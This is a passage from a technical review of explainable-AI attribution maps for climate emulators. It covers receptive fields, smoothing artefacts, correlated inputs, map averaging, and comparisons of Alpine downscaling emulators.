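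Earlier input months became more important at longer leads. At a lead of one month, the latest input month dominated. At six and nine months it still stood out, but the earlier months contributed more and the importance curves became "spiky". The climate scientist had expected longer predictions to draw on a longer history.

The change in the curves is plausible, but the spikes should be interpreted with some caution. A physical memory of past temperatures should usually fade smoothly, and there is no obvious reason why one month two years ago should matter much more than the months on either side of it. The moving average makes neighbouring months nearly interchangeable, so training could have led the network to rely on one of them by chance. The paper also doesn't report repeating the training. If the team trained a separate network for each lead time, as the single output map suggests,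 some of the differences between the curves may come from the networks' random starting weights.

The team repeated the calculation for several other ocean cells and found a similar decay, with almost identical monthly curves at each lead time. They suggested that this similarity might allow a simpler network, and left a comparison of all ocean cells to later work.

The network's design makes this similarity likely. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so if the network were linear, all cells far from the coasts and the edges of the map would have identical sensitivities. ReLUs allow the sensitivities to vary with the input, but the inputs don't include a cell's location.

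The simulated ocean is less uniform. *Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies* (Nadiga, 2021) measured how long temperature anomalies last in the same CESM2 run by calculating the time each cell's correlation with its own past takes to fall to about 37%. Anomalies lasted longer in the north, where predictability may extend to about eight years. If the correlation decays exponentially, a cell with an eight-year memory keeps 91% of an anomaly after nine months, while a cell with a one-year memory keeps 47%. An ideal nine-month forecast should treat two such cells differently. The similar curves therefore probably reflect the emulator's shared weights more than the ocean's memory.

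### The ablation test

The importance maps suggested that distant parts of the ocean had no effect on a prediction. To check this, Xu and colleagues removed a small region from the input, ran the trained emulator again and subtracted the new prediction from the original. They found "literally zero influence" on the rest of the map, except in a small area around the region's edge.

This test complements the importance maps well because it covers all the output cells at once. It also does not use DeepLIFT's rules, so a fault in DeepLIFT could not have produced the same result.

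The test is narrow, however. The paper shows one region removed from one sample, and does not state the replacement value or the lead time. It illustrates the removal with the oldest of the 36 input maps, but the text refers to "input images", so the team probably removed the region from every month. If they changed only the oldest map, the result would provide little information about the other 35.

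A single region also cannot represent the whole ocean. Perhaps only some places influence distant temperatures, in which case the test would detect a long-distance effect only if the removed region were one of them.

### Two conclusions about teleconnections

The abstract presents the results as evidence about the climate, suggesting that local processes dominate at the scales studied and that teleconnections play "a negligible role". The paper's conclusion repeats this almost word for word.

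In the section on the ablation test, Xu and colleagues interpret the same results as a sign that the emulator is missing something. They write that it neglects teleconnections, and that this contradicts what climate scientists know about the influence of distant places. They propose changing the network, for example by adding a linear layer that could connect distant cells.

These conclusions lead to opposite advice about what to build next. If distant places have a negligible effect, a smaller network that uses only nearby cells would do just as well, but if the emulator is missing real connections, it needs more long-distance links. The importance maps cannot show which conclusion is right because they would be blank over distant regions in both cases. Deciding between them requires knowing whether the emulator had an adequate opportunity to learn teleconnections.

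### What the input leaves out

The emulator's input covers the North Atlantic and a small part of the eastern Pacific in the south-western corner. Most of the tropical Pacific is missing, so the maps cannot show how the emulator would have used temperatures there to predict the Atlantic. Luo and colleagues found that their emulator's predictions were especially uncertain in the Pacific corner, probably because the rest of the Pacific, which the input leaves out, controls the temperatures there.

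An importance map can also make a distant cause look local. Suppose El Niño changes the winds over the tropical Atlantic, and the water there warms over the following months. The Atlantic input maps already contain this warming when the emulator makes its prediction. The emulator can therefore predict that the warm water will persist without any information about the Pacific, and its importance map will highlight the Atlantic. The map correctly shows which inputs the prediction used, but not that the warming originated with El Niño in the Pacific.

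The input also contains no winds, air pressure or temperatures below the surface. Teleconnections often travel through the atmosphere, so their early stages may be visible in the winds before they affect the sea surface. An emulator that receives only surface temperatures cannot use those early signs.

### How far the network can reach

Even within the North Atlantic, the architecture limits which cells can affect a prediction. Xu and colleagues do not give the emulator's receptive field, so the figures below are a new calculation from the layer table in their appendix.

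The calculation starts at one output cell and works back to the input. Suppose n neighbouring cells matter at the output of a convolution with a window k cells wide that moves s cells at a time. The number of cells that matter at its input is

s(n − 1) + k.

Steps that enlarge the map reduce the number instead. If the software doubles the grid by copying each cell, an odd number n of neighbouring cells on the fine grid comes from (n + 1)/2 cells on the coarse grid.

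| Step, from output to input | Width that matters before this step, in cells |
|---|---|
| Two 3×3 convolutions in the last stage | 5 |
| Enlargement to 70 by 125 cells | 3 |
| Block of three 3×3 convolutions | 9 |
| One 3×3 convolution | 11 |
| Enlargement to 36 by 64 cells | 6 |
| Block of six 3×3 convolutions | 18 |
| One 3×3 convolution that moves two cells at a time | 37 |
| Block of three 3×3 convolutions | 43 |
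| First convolution, 5×5, that moves two cells at a time | 89 |

The paper's table omits the window size inside the blocks, but the parameter counts confirm that it is three by three. In the first block, the three layers receive 144, 160 and 176 maps, and each produces 16 new ones. With three-by-three windows, these layers need 9 × 16 × (144 + 160 + 176) = 69,120 weights. Normalising the incoming maps takes two more parameters per map, or 960. The total is 70,080, which matches the number in the paper. The same kind of calculation shows that the last stage contains two three-by-three convolutions.

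The receptive field is therefore about 89 cells across, so nothing more than about 44 cells away can affect a prediction. This width assumes that the network enlarges its maps by copying the nearest cell, as the layer table specifies. The main text instead describes bicubic interpolation, which combines several cells and would widen the receptive field to between 105 and 109 cells.

The map is only 70 cells from north to south, so the limit matters mainly in the east-west direction. An output cell in the middle of the map can depend on every row but not on the 18 columns at either side. It can use about 71% of the map, compared with about 23% for a corner cell. If the cells are one degree wide, 44 of them span roughly 3,500 kilometres at 45°N.

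This changes what the ablation test can show. The zero effect more than 44 cells from the removed region was guaranteed before training began, so it is not evidence about the climate or even about what the network learned. The lack of a visible effect at 20 or 30 cells is more informative, because the architecture allows one. (An exact zero at that distance would be surprising in a network of this kind, so the changes there may simply have been too small to see in the plotted map.)

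### Why the learned neighbourhood is even smaller

The highlighted neighbourhoods are much smaller than 89 cells, so the edge of the receptive field cannot fully explain them. But cells near the edge usually have little influence on the output, because they can reach it by far fewer routes through the layers than cells in the middle can. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence tends towards a Gaussian distribution as layers are added, and takes up only a fraction of the full receptive field.

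We can roughly estimate how strong this effect could be in the North Atlantic emulator by assuming that every convolution gives equal weight to all the cells in its window. Along the route through every layer in the table, influence would then spread with a standard deviation of nine or ten cells, and about 95% of it would lie within 19 cells of the target in the east-west direction. A DenseNet also has shorter routes that skip some layers, and these would concentrate the influence further.

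Training can widen or narrow this pattern, but the estimate means that researchers should expect a fairly local map from this architecture even before training. Only the difference between the expected and observed widths needs another explanation. It is hard to tell how large that difference is because the paper does not give the observed width.

### What persistence would look like

A simple forecast could produce the same local pattern. Persistence predicts that the latest temperature anomaly will not change. Damped persistence multiplies the anomaly by a factor below one for each month of lead time. If an anomaly of 0.8 °C shrinks by 5% a month, the forecast nine months ahead is 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.5 °C.

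An importance map of damped persistence would highlight only one cell in the latest month. An emulator that had learned little more than persistence would therefore produce maps similar to those in the study, with a small highlighted neighbourhood and a peak at the most recent month. Its predictions could also look good, because ocean temperatures change slowly and the moving average slows their changes further.

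Comparing the emulator's error with that of damped persistence could rule this out. The 2021 paper shows maps of targets, predictions and errors but gives no skill score against persistence. Its importance maps may therefore describe an emulator that learned a great deal about the ocean but needed only local processes, or one that mostly copied the latest temperature map.

Luo and colleagues later made this comparison with new versions of the network, at leads of up to 18 months. Averaged over the region, the networks mostly had lower errors than damped persistence. This makes it more likely that the 2021 emulator had also learned something beyond persistence. But the later networks have a different design, and a regional average does not show where the improvement came from.

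### Evidence from other models

Some evidence favours a mostly local explanation. Nadiga found the long memory in the north by comparing each cell only with its own past. If an anomaly can last for years, a cell's present temperature should be a good guide to its temperature a few months later, and distant cells may add little information.

His forecasts, however, used no local inputs. He described the whole North Atlantic with a set of basin-wide temperature patterns, then predicted how strongly each pattern would appear in later months. The first four patterns accounted for about half of the variance and the first thirty for about 95%. He compared a linear model with a small recurrent network, and both produced useful forecasts. He stopped at 18 months because most of the skill had gone, though the predicted and true anomalies still had a correlation of about 0.4.

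Basin-wide patterns show that distant cells tend to vary together, but the patterns' success does not prove that distant places influence each other. If every cell kept its temperature, a pattern made of those cells would also persist, and a model could predict it. Since distant cells tend to vary together, much of the information in a distant cell may already be available nearby, where it is easier for a convolutional network to use. An area that contains useful information may therefore be blank on the network's importance map because that information is redundant.

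At much longer lead times, one region seems to matter. Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on climate-model output to predict sea surface temperatures from snapshots of the ocean or atmosphere. The ocean variables gave better predictions than standard baselines up to 25 years ahead, provided that the data included the processes behind climate trends, such as human-caused warming. The successful predictions consistently came from the same region, near the Gulf Stream and the North Atlantic Current. This is consistent with the result for one to nine months, because slow ocean processes have much more time to act over decades, but it suggests that a finding of local dependence should not be extended to longer leads.

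### The revised network

Luo and colleagues took up the proposal to connect distant cells. Connecting every cell of a full map to every other would require about 77 million weights for a single map, so they added a fully connected layer in the middle of the network, where the maps have shrunk to 18 by 32 cells. The network condenses its information into one such map of 576 values, and the new layer connects each value to all the others with about 332,000 weights. The result then rejoins the ordinary convolutional path. With this layer, every input cell can in principle affect every output cell.

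They wanted the fully connected layer to learn distant interactions so that the convolutions could handle local ones. The obvious test of the 2021 conclusions would be to train the network with and without this layer and compare the errors at each lead time. A clear improvement with the layer would show that the original emulator had been missing useful information from distant parts of the basin. Unchanged errors would support the view that local temperatures are sufficient, at least when the input is limited to the North Atlantic surface. The paper describes both designs but does not report this comparison. It also has no importance maps, so it does not show whether the revised network used its new connections.

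## Interpreting importance when inputs are smoothed or correlated

When neighbouring cells or successive months carry nearly the same information, an importance map can describe the network correctly but still mislead readers about where the useful information is.

### Two inputs with the same information

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every training sample, and the correct output equals both of them. Many functions predict it perfectly, including these three:

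| Function | Saliency of x₁ | Saliency of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 3 | −2 |

Each map accurately describes its own function, and no test on similar data can show that one function is better than another. In the first map, x₂ scores zero even though the prediction could be made from x₂ alone.

Chance can decide which function a network learns. In a linear network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, equal inputs mean that each step of plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, training ends at 0.7 and 0.3. If they start at −0.2 and 0.4, it ends at 0.2 and 0.8. The two maps rank the inputs in opposite orders because of the random starting weights. (Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would pull both networks towards equal weights.)

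Inputs that are merely similar cause a milder version of the same problem. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.92, their difference has only about 1/23 of the variance of their sum. A linear regression would therefore estimate the sum of their weights almost five times as precisely as the difference. With enough data, the regression would also determine how the weight is split between the two inputs, but this takes many more samples than accurate prediction does.

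### What a 12-month average does to noise

A 12-month moving average of pure noise produces a correlation of 0.92 between successive months. The calculation below is new and uses idealised data, so it shows what smoothing can produce, not what happened in any particular study.

Let T[k] be the temperature anomaly in month k. Every month is independent of the others and has the same variance, so the past contains no information about the future. The smoothed value is

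x[k] = (T[k] + T[k−1] + … + T[k−11])/12.

Two smoothed values h months apart share 12 − h months, so their correlation is 1 − h/12, falling to zero at 12 months. Persistence therefore has a correlation of 0.92 with the correct value one month ahead and 0.50 six months ahead. This apparent skill arises because the input already contains some of the target's months, 11 of the 12 at a lead time of one month.

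An emulator can do better than persistence. When the average moves forward by one month, a new month enters and the oldest one drops out:

x[0] − x[−1] = (T[0] − T[−12])/12.

Nothing in the inputs helps to predict T[0], but an emulator that receives the 36 smoothed values from x[−1] to x[−36] can estimate T[−12], which has already happened.

Multiplying a smoothed value by 12 gives the total of its 12 months. For x[−1], this total is T[−12] plus the eleven months after it, S₁. For x[−12], it is T[−12] plus the eleven months before it, S₂. For x[−13], it is S₂ plus T[−24]. Continuing with x[−24], x[−25] and x[−36] brings in T[−36] and two more eleven-month totals, S₃ and S₄. A guess for T[−12] then fixes all the other unknowns, and the best guess is the one that minimises

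T[−12]² + T[−24]² + T[−36]² + (S₁² + S₂² + S₃² + S₄²)/11.

The totals are divided by 11 because each has 11 times the variance of a single month. Setting the derivative to zero gives

estimate of T[−12] = 12 × (x[−1] + 25x[−12] − 24x[−13] + 13x[−24] − 12x[−25] + x[−36])/37.

Subtracting one twelfth of this estimate from x[−1] gives the prediction:

x[0] ≈ (36x[−1] − 25x[−12] + 24x[−13] − 13x[−24] + 12x[−25] − x[−36])/37.

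This is the best linear predictor if its errors are uncorrelated with every input. That condition gives one "normal equation" per input, in which the weighted sum of all the inputs' correlations with that input must equal the target's correlation with it.

- For x[−1], the weighted sum is (36 × 1 − 25 × 1/12)/37 = 11/12, which is the correlation between x[0] and x[−1].
- For x[−12], it is (36 × 1/12 − 25 × 1 + 24 × 11/12)/37 = 0, and x[0] and x[−12] are indeed uncorrelated.

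The other 34 equations also hold, so the remaining 30 months get no weight. The predictor's mean squared error is about a third lower than that of damped persistence, so training should favor it.

### Importance that reaches back three years

The same approach gives the best weights for a prediction six months ahead.

| Input month | Weight, one month ahead | Weight, six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
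| −1 | 36/37 | 129/148 |
| −7 | 0 | −3/4 |
| −12 | −25/37 | 3/74 |
| −13 | 24/37 | 43/74 |
| −19 | 0 | −1/2 |
| −24 | −13/37 | 3/37 |
| −25 | 12/37 | 43/148 |
| −31 | 0 | −1/4 |
| −36 | −1/37 | 9/74 |

The weights are also the predictor's sensitivities. Since all the smoothed inputs have the same variance, the average size of each month's attribution, measured from a baseline of zero, is proportional to its absolute weight. Sensitivity and attribution therefore show the same pattern:

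| Lead time | Correlation, persistence | Correlation, best predictor | Months with any weight | Latest month's share of total absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.92 | 0.94 | 6 | 32% |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.66 | 9 | 25% |
| 9 months | 0.25 | 0.45 | 9 | 25% |

A faithful map of a perfect predictor would show sharp peaks one and two years back, with some importance even three years back. At longer leads, more months would matter and the latest would matter less. These data have no memory, but a reader could easily conclude from the maps that ocean temperature has years of memory and that longer predictions draw on a longer history. Averaging the maps over many dates would not help, because the weights are the same on every date.

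Xu and colleagues also used a 12-month average, and their monthly curves became spikier at longer leads. The calculation does not establish that smoothing caused those spikes, because simulated ocean temperatures have memory and a network trained on 1,280 samples may not find the best predictor. But the equation for x[0] − x[−1] holds for any data, so an emulator of 12-month averages can generally improve its predictions by estimating the month that drops out of the average.

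### Inputs that help without being related to the target

At a lead of one month, x[−12] and all earlier inputs are uncorrelated with the target, yet they receive 68% of the total absolute weight. Statisticians call such inputs suppressor variables. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes them as inputs that have no statistical association with the target but improve the prediction through another input. Here the other input is x[−1], which combines eleven months that are still in the target with one that is not, and the older inputs help remove that extra month.

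Whether a map should highlight suppressors depends on what importance means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes an input's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the target. Month −12 is important only in the first sense. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes many popular methods for highlighting suppressors.

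The highlighting is useful for judging an emulator, because an error in month −12 would change the prediction. It is misleading as evidence that last year's temperature affects this month's. Plotting each input's correlation with the target beside the importance map makes this mistake less likely. In the noise example, the correlation falls steadily to zero at 12 months, where the map has its second-highest peak. A high score with almost no correlation suggests a suppressor, although a nonlinear effect could produce the same pattern.

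### Equally good networks with different maps

Higgs and colleagues found that the Earth-science studies they reviewed mention correlated inputs, or try to reduce their effect, but don't measure that effect. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues measured it in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (2025), using artificial data for which they knew the correct attributions.

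One study generated maps of sea surface temperature anomalies for 460 ocean cells, using correlations between cells from a real temperature record. Each cell's anomaly went through its own randomly chosen piecewise-linear function, and the output was the sum of the 460 results. A cell's correct attribution was its term in the sum. The study then created nine datasets with progressively stronger correlations by mixing in a correlation matrix in which all cells vary in perfect step.

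For each dataset, the study trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. It repeated this with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million samples, for a total of 360 networks. It explained 100 validation samples per network with input times gradient and with SHAP, and compared the resulting attribution maps with the correct attributions and with each other.

Stronger correlations did not make the attribution maps worse on average. With 1,000 samples, average agreement with the correct attributions rose at first, probably because more uniform temperature maps made the task easier. But agreement varied considerably more between maps, especially in the four most strongly correlated datasets. Some maps matched the correct attributions better than before, and others much worse.

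With a million samples, the maps were close to the correct attributions no matter how strong the correlations were. This fits the regression example, in which enough data determine how the weight divides between similar inputs. But few climate emulators have that much data. The North Atlantic emulator had 1,280 training samples, which is close to the smallest number in the experiment.

The spread could have come from the explanation methods or from the networks themselves. To find out, Krell and colleagues tested whether replacing the values of high-scoring input cells changed the output more than replacing those of low-scoring cells. The maps generally did as well on this test when correlations were strong as when they were weak. Krell and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned different functions and that the maps mostly described those functions accurately.

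Krell and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial function contains no interactions between cells and that all the networks were fully connected. Convolutional emulators of a real ocean, where cells do interact, could behave differently.

### Retraining from several starting points

The experiment also supports a check that researchers can make without knowing the correct attributions. The more closely the ten networks' maps agreed with each other, the more closely they agreed with the correct attributions, and the relationship was roughly linear. A researcher can train several copies of an emulator from different random starting weights, compute each copy's attribution maps for the same predictions, and correlate the maps. If the copies predict equally well but their maps differ, the data do not determine the pattern in any one map.

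Strong agreement is less conclusive, because all the copies may have learned the same artefact. The best linear predictor of smoothed noise is unique, so well-trained copies would all produce nearly identical maps highlighting months −12 and −13, even though the unsmoothed noise has no memory.

### Grouping correlated inputs

For correlated inputs on a map, adding up the scores of similar inputs is more practical than dropping some of them, as is common with tabular data, because a single cell means little by itself and networks rely on spatial patterns. In the example of two equal inputs, the three functions had very different importance maps, but the scores in each map added up to 1.

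Krell and colleagues tested this with square blocks of cells. Using two-by-two blocks instead of single cells substantially increased agreement with the correct attributions, which means that much of the disagreement had been between close neighbours. Adding up single-cell SHAP scores worked almost as well as computing SHAP for whole blocks, so grouping can require almost no extra computation. This result may depend on the lack of interactions in their artificial function.

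*Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* found that explanations of FogNet, a convolutional network that forecasts coastal fog, depended heavily on how the inputs were grouped, and that relying on one grouping could be misleading. The paper recommends comparing several groupings, since each tests something different about the model.

The predictor for smoothed noise shows how much the choice can matter. The table lists the nonzero sensitivities at a one-month lead, multiplied by 37. A group's score is the effect of warming all its months by the same amount.

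| Grouping | Scores, from latest to oldest |
|---|---|
| Single months | 36, −25, 24, −13, 12, −1 |
| Pairs: −1 with −2, −3 with −4, and so on | 36, −25, 24, −13, 12, −1 |
| Latest month alone, then −2 with −3, −4 with −5, and so on | 36, −1, −1, −1 |
| Blocks of 12 months | 11, 11, 11 |

Shifting the pairs by one month removes nearly all the importance of the older months, because month −12 is then grouped with month −13 and their opposite effects cancel. With 12-month blocks, all three years seem equally important. All four rows are correct for the same predictor. The scores that cancel are also correct, because the predictor uses the difference between months −12 and −13. Comparing the signed sums with the sums of absolute values reveals such cancellations.

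### Repeating the analysis without the smoothing

Smoothing noise can create patterns that look like slow changes in the climate. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2014), in *Change points and temporal dependence in reconstructions of annual temperature*, demonstrated this with 500 independent random numbers, which showed marked dips and trends after smoothing. They also tested unsmoothed temperature reconstructions for parts of Europe and found little sign of a sustained cold period before the twentieth century. With a 30-year moving average, the same records appeared to show long cold episodes. Their doubts about a Little Ice Age in Europe run against the consensus, but smoothing has this effect on random numbers whether or not those doubts are justified.

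A researcher who wants to predict 12-month averages can keep the smoothed target and train a second emulator on unsmoothed inputs. Subtracting each calendar month's long-term mean removes the average seasonal cycle without mixing different months together. For noise without memory, the best prediction one month ahead is then

x[0] ≈ (T[−1] + T[−2] + … + T[−11])/12.

With unsmoothed inputs, the map would show eleven equally important months and nothing earlier. At a lead of six months, only the latest six months would matter, and at nine months only the latest three. With smoothed inputs, importance instead reaches back three years at every lead. If an emulator still depends on temperatures from two years ago when its inputs are unsmoothed, input smoothing cannot be the reason.

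Changing the length of the average is another option. *Low-Pass Filtering, Heat Flux, and Atlantic Multidecadal Variability* (Cane, Clement and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to study slow temperature swings in the North Atlantic. In the model, random heating disturbs the ocean and the disturbance fades within months. Filtering out fast variations gave the model's temperatures correlations lasting for years, and the shape of those correlations came almost entirely from the filter.

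Cane and colleagues point out that a peak created by filtering shifts to a different lag when the filter changes, while a peak from a real slow oscillation stays at the same lag. An earlier study of climate models had found that the rate of warming was most strongly correlated with the temperature 4, 8 and 10 to 11 years later, using filters of 10, 20 and 30 years. For filtered noise, Cane and colleagues expected 4, 8 and 12 years. The same test works for importance maps. With a nine-month average, the noise predictor's peaks would move from months −12, −13, −24 and −25 to months −9, −10, −18, −19, −27 and −28.

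### Training the emulator on noise

The most direct check is to run the whole procedure on data with no relationship to find. Klavans, Clement and Cane (2019) did something similar for correlations in *Variable External Forcing Obscures the Weak Relationship between the NAO*. The North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) is a varying difference in air pressure between the regions of Iceland and the Azores. They smoothed the output of one climate model and found that a positive NAO seemed to be followed by warm water moving north from the subtropics over several years.

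The correlations were significant in the usual test of whether they differ from zero. Klavans and colleagues instead tested whether they differed from those the filter would create by itself. The apparent movement was then no longer significant, and only a small warming in the far north remained, about ten years after the positive NAO. They add that a less strict threshold might still allow some northward movement.

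The equivalent check for an emulator has four steps:

1. Remove the seasonal cycle from the original monthly maps and shuffle the maps in time. Each map keeps its spatial pattern, but the sequence loses its memory.
2. Smooth the shuffled sequence and prepare the samples exactly as for the real data.
3. Train the same network on these samples and compute its importance maps with the same method and baseline.
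4. Repeat with several shuffles, and compare the real emulator's map with the range of results.

The third step requires a new network because feeding noise to the emulator trained on real data would mainly show what that emulator had already learned.

Shuffled data are a lenient comparison, because even an ocean without slow processes keeps its temperature anomalies for a few months. Cane and colleagues estimated a memory of about four months for part of the North Atlantic in CESM1, the predecessor of the model behind the North Atlantic emulator. A stricter test would use artificial data with this memory, in which each month keeps about 78% of the previous month's anomaly and adds new noise. Peaks two years back that also appear in this test would not be evidence of longer ocean memory.

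## Averaging maps and comparing emulators

Thousands of importance maps are too many to study one by one, so researchers average them, add up the scores or keep only the largest scores. Each of these steps discards information, which can make two emulators look more alike or more different than they are.

### When scores have opposite signs

Suppose a network predicts rainfall from the temperatures of a western and an eastern stretch of ocean. On one date, the sensitivities are 0.6 for the west and −0.6 for the east. On a date in a different season, the signs are reversed.

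| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| First date | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Second date | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean of signed scores | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean of positive parts | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean of negative parts | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The signed mean suggests that the network ignores both regions. The mean of absolute values shows that the network uses them, but not that their effects on the prediction always have opposite signs. A slight, equal warming of both regions would leave the prediction unchanged on either date.

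Averaging the positive and negative parts separately, as Xu and colleagues did for the North Atlantic, preserves more information. Their sum is the signed mean, and the positive average minus the negative one is the mean absolute value. The two averages still don't show that the regions oppose each other.

In *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) average products of sensitivities instead of the sensitivities themselves. For each date, they multiply the sensitivities to every pair of inputs to form a matrix, then average the matrices. Reversing all the signs in a map leaves the products unchanged, so opposite maps reinforce each other. In the example, the entry for west times east is −0.36 on both dates. It is negative because the two sensitivities have opposite signs. The full matrix for the North Atlantic emulator would have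 about 99 billion entries, so a researcher would have to approximate it.

Signed attributions can cancel completely when averaged over time. For a linear model with the long-term average as the baseline, each input's signed scores average to zero over the dates that define the baseline, however strongly the model depends on that input.

Averaging absolute values avoids this but makes noise look like importance. If a score varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, its mean absolute value is about 0.8, no matter how many dates the average includes. The signed mean over 1,280 independent dates would typically differ from zero by about 0.03. Dropping the signs can also make different methods look more alike. In the Lorenz-63 emulator, the plain gradient and the input-weighted attributions were almost uncorrelated, but Higgs and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.35 when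 they compared only the sizes of the scores.

### Composites and totals

A composite is an average over dates that share an outcome, such as El Niño years. It keeps El Niño from cancelling with La Niña, its cold counterpart. In a linear model, a composite of attributions equals each coefficient times the average anomaly during the chosen events. The map will therefore partly resemble the events' temperature pattern, and strong events will count more than weak ones. In the same model, a composite of sensitivities would be the same whichever dates were chosen.

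Two studies of El Niño networks use composites with different significance tests. *ResoNet* (2023) applies integrated gradients to ten El Niño years and keeps regions whose scores are significantly higher than the 1982–2021 average. *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) averages the gradients of CTEFNet over 11 El Niño events and keeps cells where the mean differs significantly from zero. Only the *ResoNet* test isolates what matters more in El Niño years than usual, because the CTEFNet test keeps scores that are consistent across the events even if they are the same in every other year.

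A map that is consistent across events might still change if the emulator were retrained. If CTEFNet were linear, its gradients would be identical for all 11 events, and every nonzero score would pass the test, including scores due to the random starting weights. The 95% threshold also lets through about one in 20 of the cells whose true mean is zero. On CTEFNet's grid of 120 by 180 cells, that could be as many as 1,080 cells per map, and they may form convincing patches if neighbouring scores vary together.

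Researchers also add up scores to rank months or variables, and the ranking again depends on how they group the scores. For example, the Alpine emulator of Baño-Medina and colleagues receives temperature at three heights, and totaling the scores for each height separately can understate the importance of temperature as a whole.

### Thresholds and percentages

Baño-Medina and colleagues processed each day's integrated-gradients map in five steps:

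1. Take the absolute value of every score.
2. Set scores below 0.0015 to zero, to reduce the noise from shattered gradients.
3. Divide each score by the day's total, so that the scores become percentages.
4. Set scores below 0.15% to zero.
5. Divide by the new total, so that the percentages add up to 100 again.

They then averaged the results over the training period, which gave one map for each input variable at each height.

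The steps make different days comparable but can make a map look more local than it is. Suppose, after step 3, ten inputs near the target have 5% each and 1,000 distant inputs have 0.05% each.

| | Ten nearby inputs | 1,000 distant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total after step 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Total after step 5 | 100% | 0% |

Half of the total importance came from distant inputs, but the final map shows none of it. If importance were shared equally among the emulator's 1,820 input values, each would have about 0.055%, well below the 0.15% threshold. At most 666 inputs (37%) can reach that threshold on any one day. Reporting how much of the total importance each threshold removes, and repeating the analysis with a lower threshold, would show whether this loss matters.

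Percentages also hide the size of the response. If one emulator's prediction rises by 1 °C for each degree of warming overhead and another's rises by only 0.5 °C, their percentage maps can be identical. Since every day's map adds to 100%, an ordinary day also counts as much as an extreme one in the average.

### Two ways to train an Alpine emulator

Baño-Medina and colleagues used these maps to compare two ways of training an emulator of ALADIN63, a regional climate model. ALADIN63 uses weather from a global model at the edges of its area but simulates the weather inside the area itself, so the two models can produce different weather over the Alps on the same day.

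Both emulators predict ALADIN63's daily near-surface temperature. One, here called the regional-input emulator, was trained on ALADIN63's own fields, coarsened to a 1.5-degree grid. The other, the global-input emulator, was trained on the same variables taken directly from the driving global model. The paper calls these approaches "perfect prognosis" and "model output statistics", respectively.

The team trained separate networks for three driving models, NorESM, CNRM and MPI. They trained on 1996–2005 and 2090–2099 from a high-emissions scenario and tested on 2041–2050. The test climate lay between the two training climates, so the emulators did not have to extrapolate to greater warming.

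The table shows the results with NorESM as the driving model.

| Emulator | Typical error | Correlation of yearly values, north of the mountains | Correlation, south of the mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional-input | About 1 °C | Above 0.95 | Above 0.9 |
| Global-input | 2–3 °C | Above 0.9 | Down to 0.7 |

The global-input emulator's average error over the year was small, but in many places this was because larger winter and summer errors cancelled out.

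The regional-input emulator has a smaller practical advantage than its 1 °C error suggests. Achieving that error requires coarsened ALADIN63 fields, which are available only after running ALADIN63, the step an emulator is meant to avoid. In practice, a user would have to give it fields from the global model. When Baño-Medina and colleagues did so, its typical error was slightly higher than the global-input emulator's. Adjusting the monthly means of the global fields to match ALADIN63 removed much of the systematic error, but the regional-input emulator's error scores were still not clearly better. Earlier studies had used such scores to recommend the global-input approach.

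### How the maps changed the judgement

The importance maps showed a much clearer difference. For winter temperature at one place near the Alps and another in Poland, the regional-input emulators gave maps centred on the target. These maps were very similar whether NorESM or CNRM had driven the simulation. The global-input maps were scattered or displaced and changed with the driving model. Those for NorESM were the hardest to interpret, while those for CNRM and MPI looked more like the regional-input maps.

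Baño-Medina and colleagues measured this by correlating maps of humidity about 1,500 metres above sea level for four places and all three driving models. With regional inputs, maps agreed closely across driving models for the same place, but not between different places. With global inputs, the correlations were medium or low in both comparisons.

The architecture did not force the regional-input maps to agree. The network's last layer has separate weights for each output point, and a separate network was trained for each driving model. The similarity of the maps therefore suggests that the data determined the pattern. The five processing steps favour local maps, but they were the same for both emulators, so they cannot by themselves explain the difference between them.

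Baño-Medina and colleagues concluded that the regional-input approach deserves more confidence, contrary to the earlier recommendation. They suggest that the global-input networks learned chance relationships because the global fields match ALADIN63's weather less closely from day to day. This is plausible, but some of the displacement could be real. If ALADIN63 moves a storm away from its position in the global model, the most useful global input may not be directly above the target. Training several copies of each network for the same driving model would help distinguish such shifts from chance relationships.

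### Why consistent maps did not ensure transfer

An emulator would be most useful if it could reproduce what ALADIN63 would do with a new driving model, but neither approach could. The two emulators' errors usually had similar spatial patterns, though the regional-input emulator's errors were smaller. Swapping the training and test models reversed the sign of the errors, which suggests that they came from differences between the global models.

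A simplified example shows why correcting the inputs does not help. Suppose global model A is 1 °C colder than the ALADIN63 simulation it drives, and global model B is 1 °C warmer than the one it drives. An emulator trained on A's simulation needs 1 °C added to A's temperatures. With B's uncorrected temperatures, the emulator's prediction is about 1 °C too warm, and adding the same correction makes it 2 °C too warm. B's temperatures need 1 °C subtracted instead, but finding that out requires running ALADIN63 with B.

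An importance map cannot reveal biased inputs. In a linear emulator with coefficients w, an input error b changes the prediction by w₁b₁ + … + wₙbₙ but does not change the coefficients, so the sensitivity map stays the same. The emulator can depend on the right places and still predict the wrong temperature because the input values there are biased.

Baño-Medina and colleagues suggest training on simulations from several global models, so that the emulator learns how ALADIN63 responds to different biases, though this may reduce its accuracy for any one global model. They also cite evidence that the mismatch between regional and global models nearly disappears when both use the same external influences, such as aerosols.

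### Distant regions in El Niño forecasts

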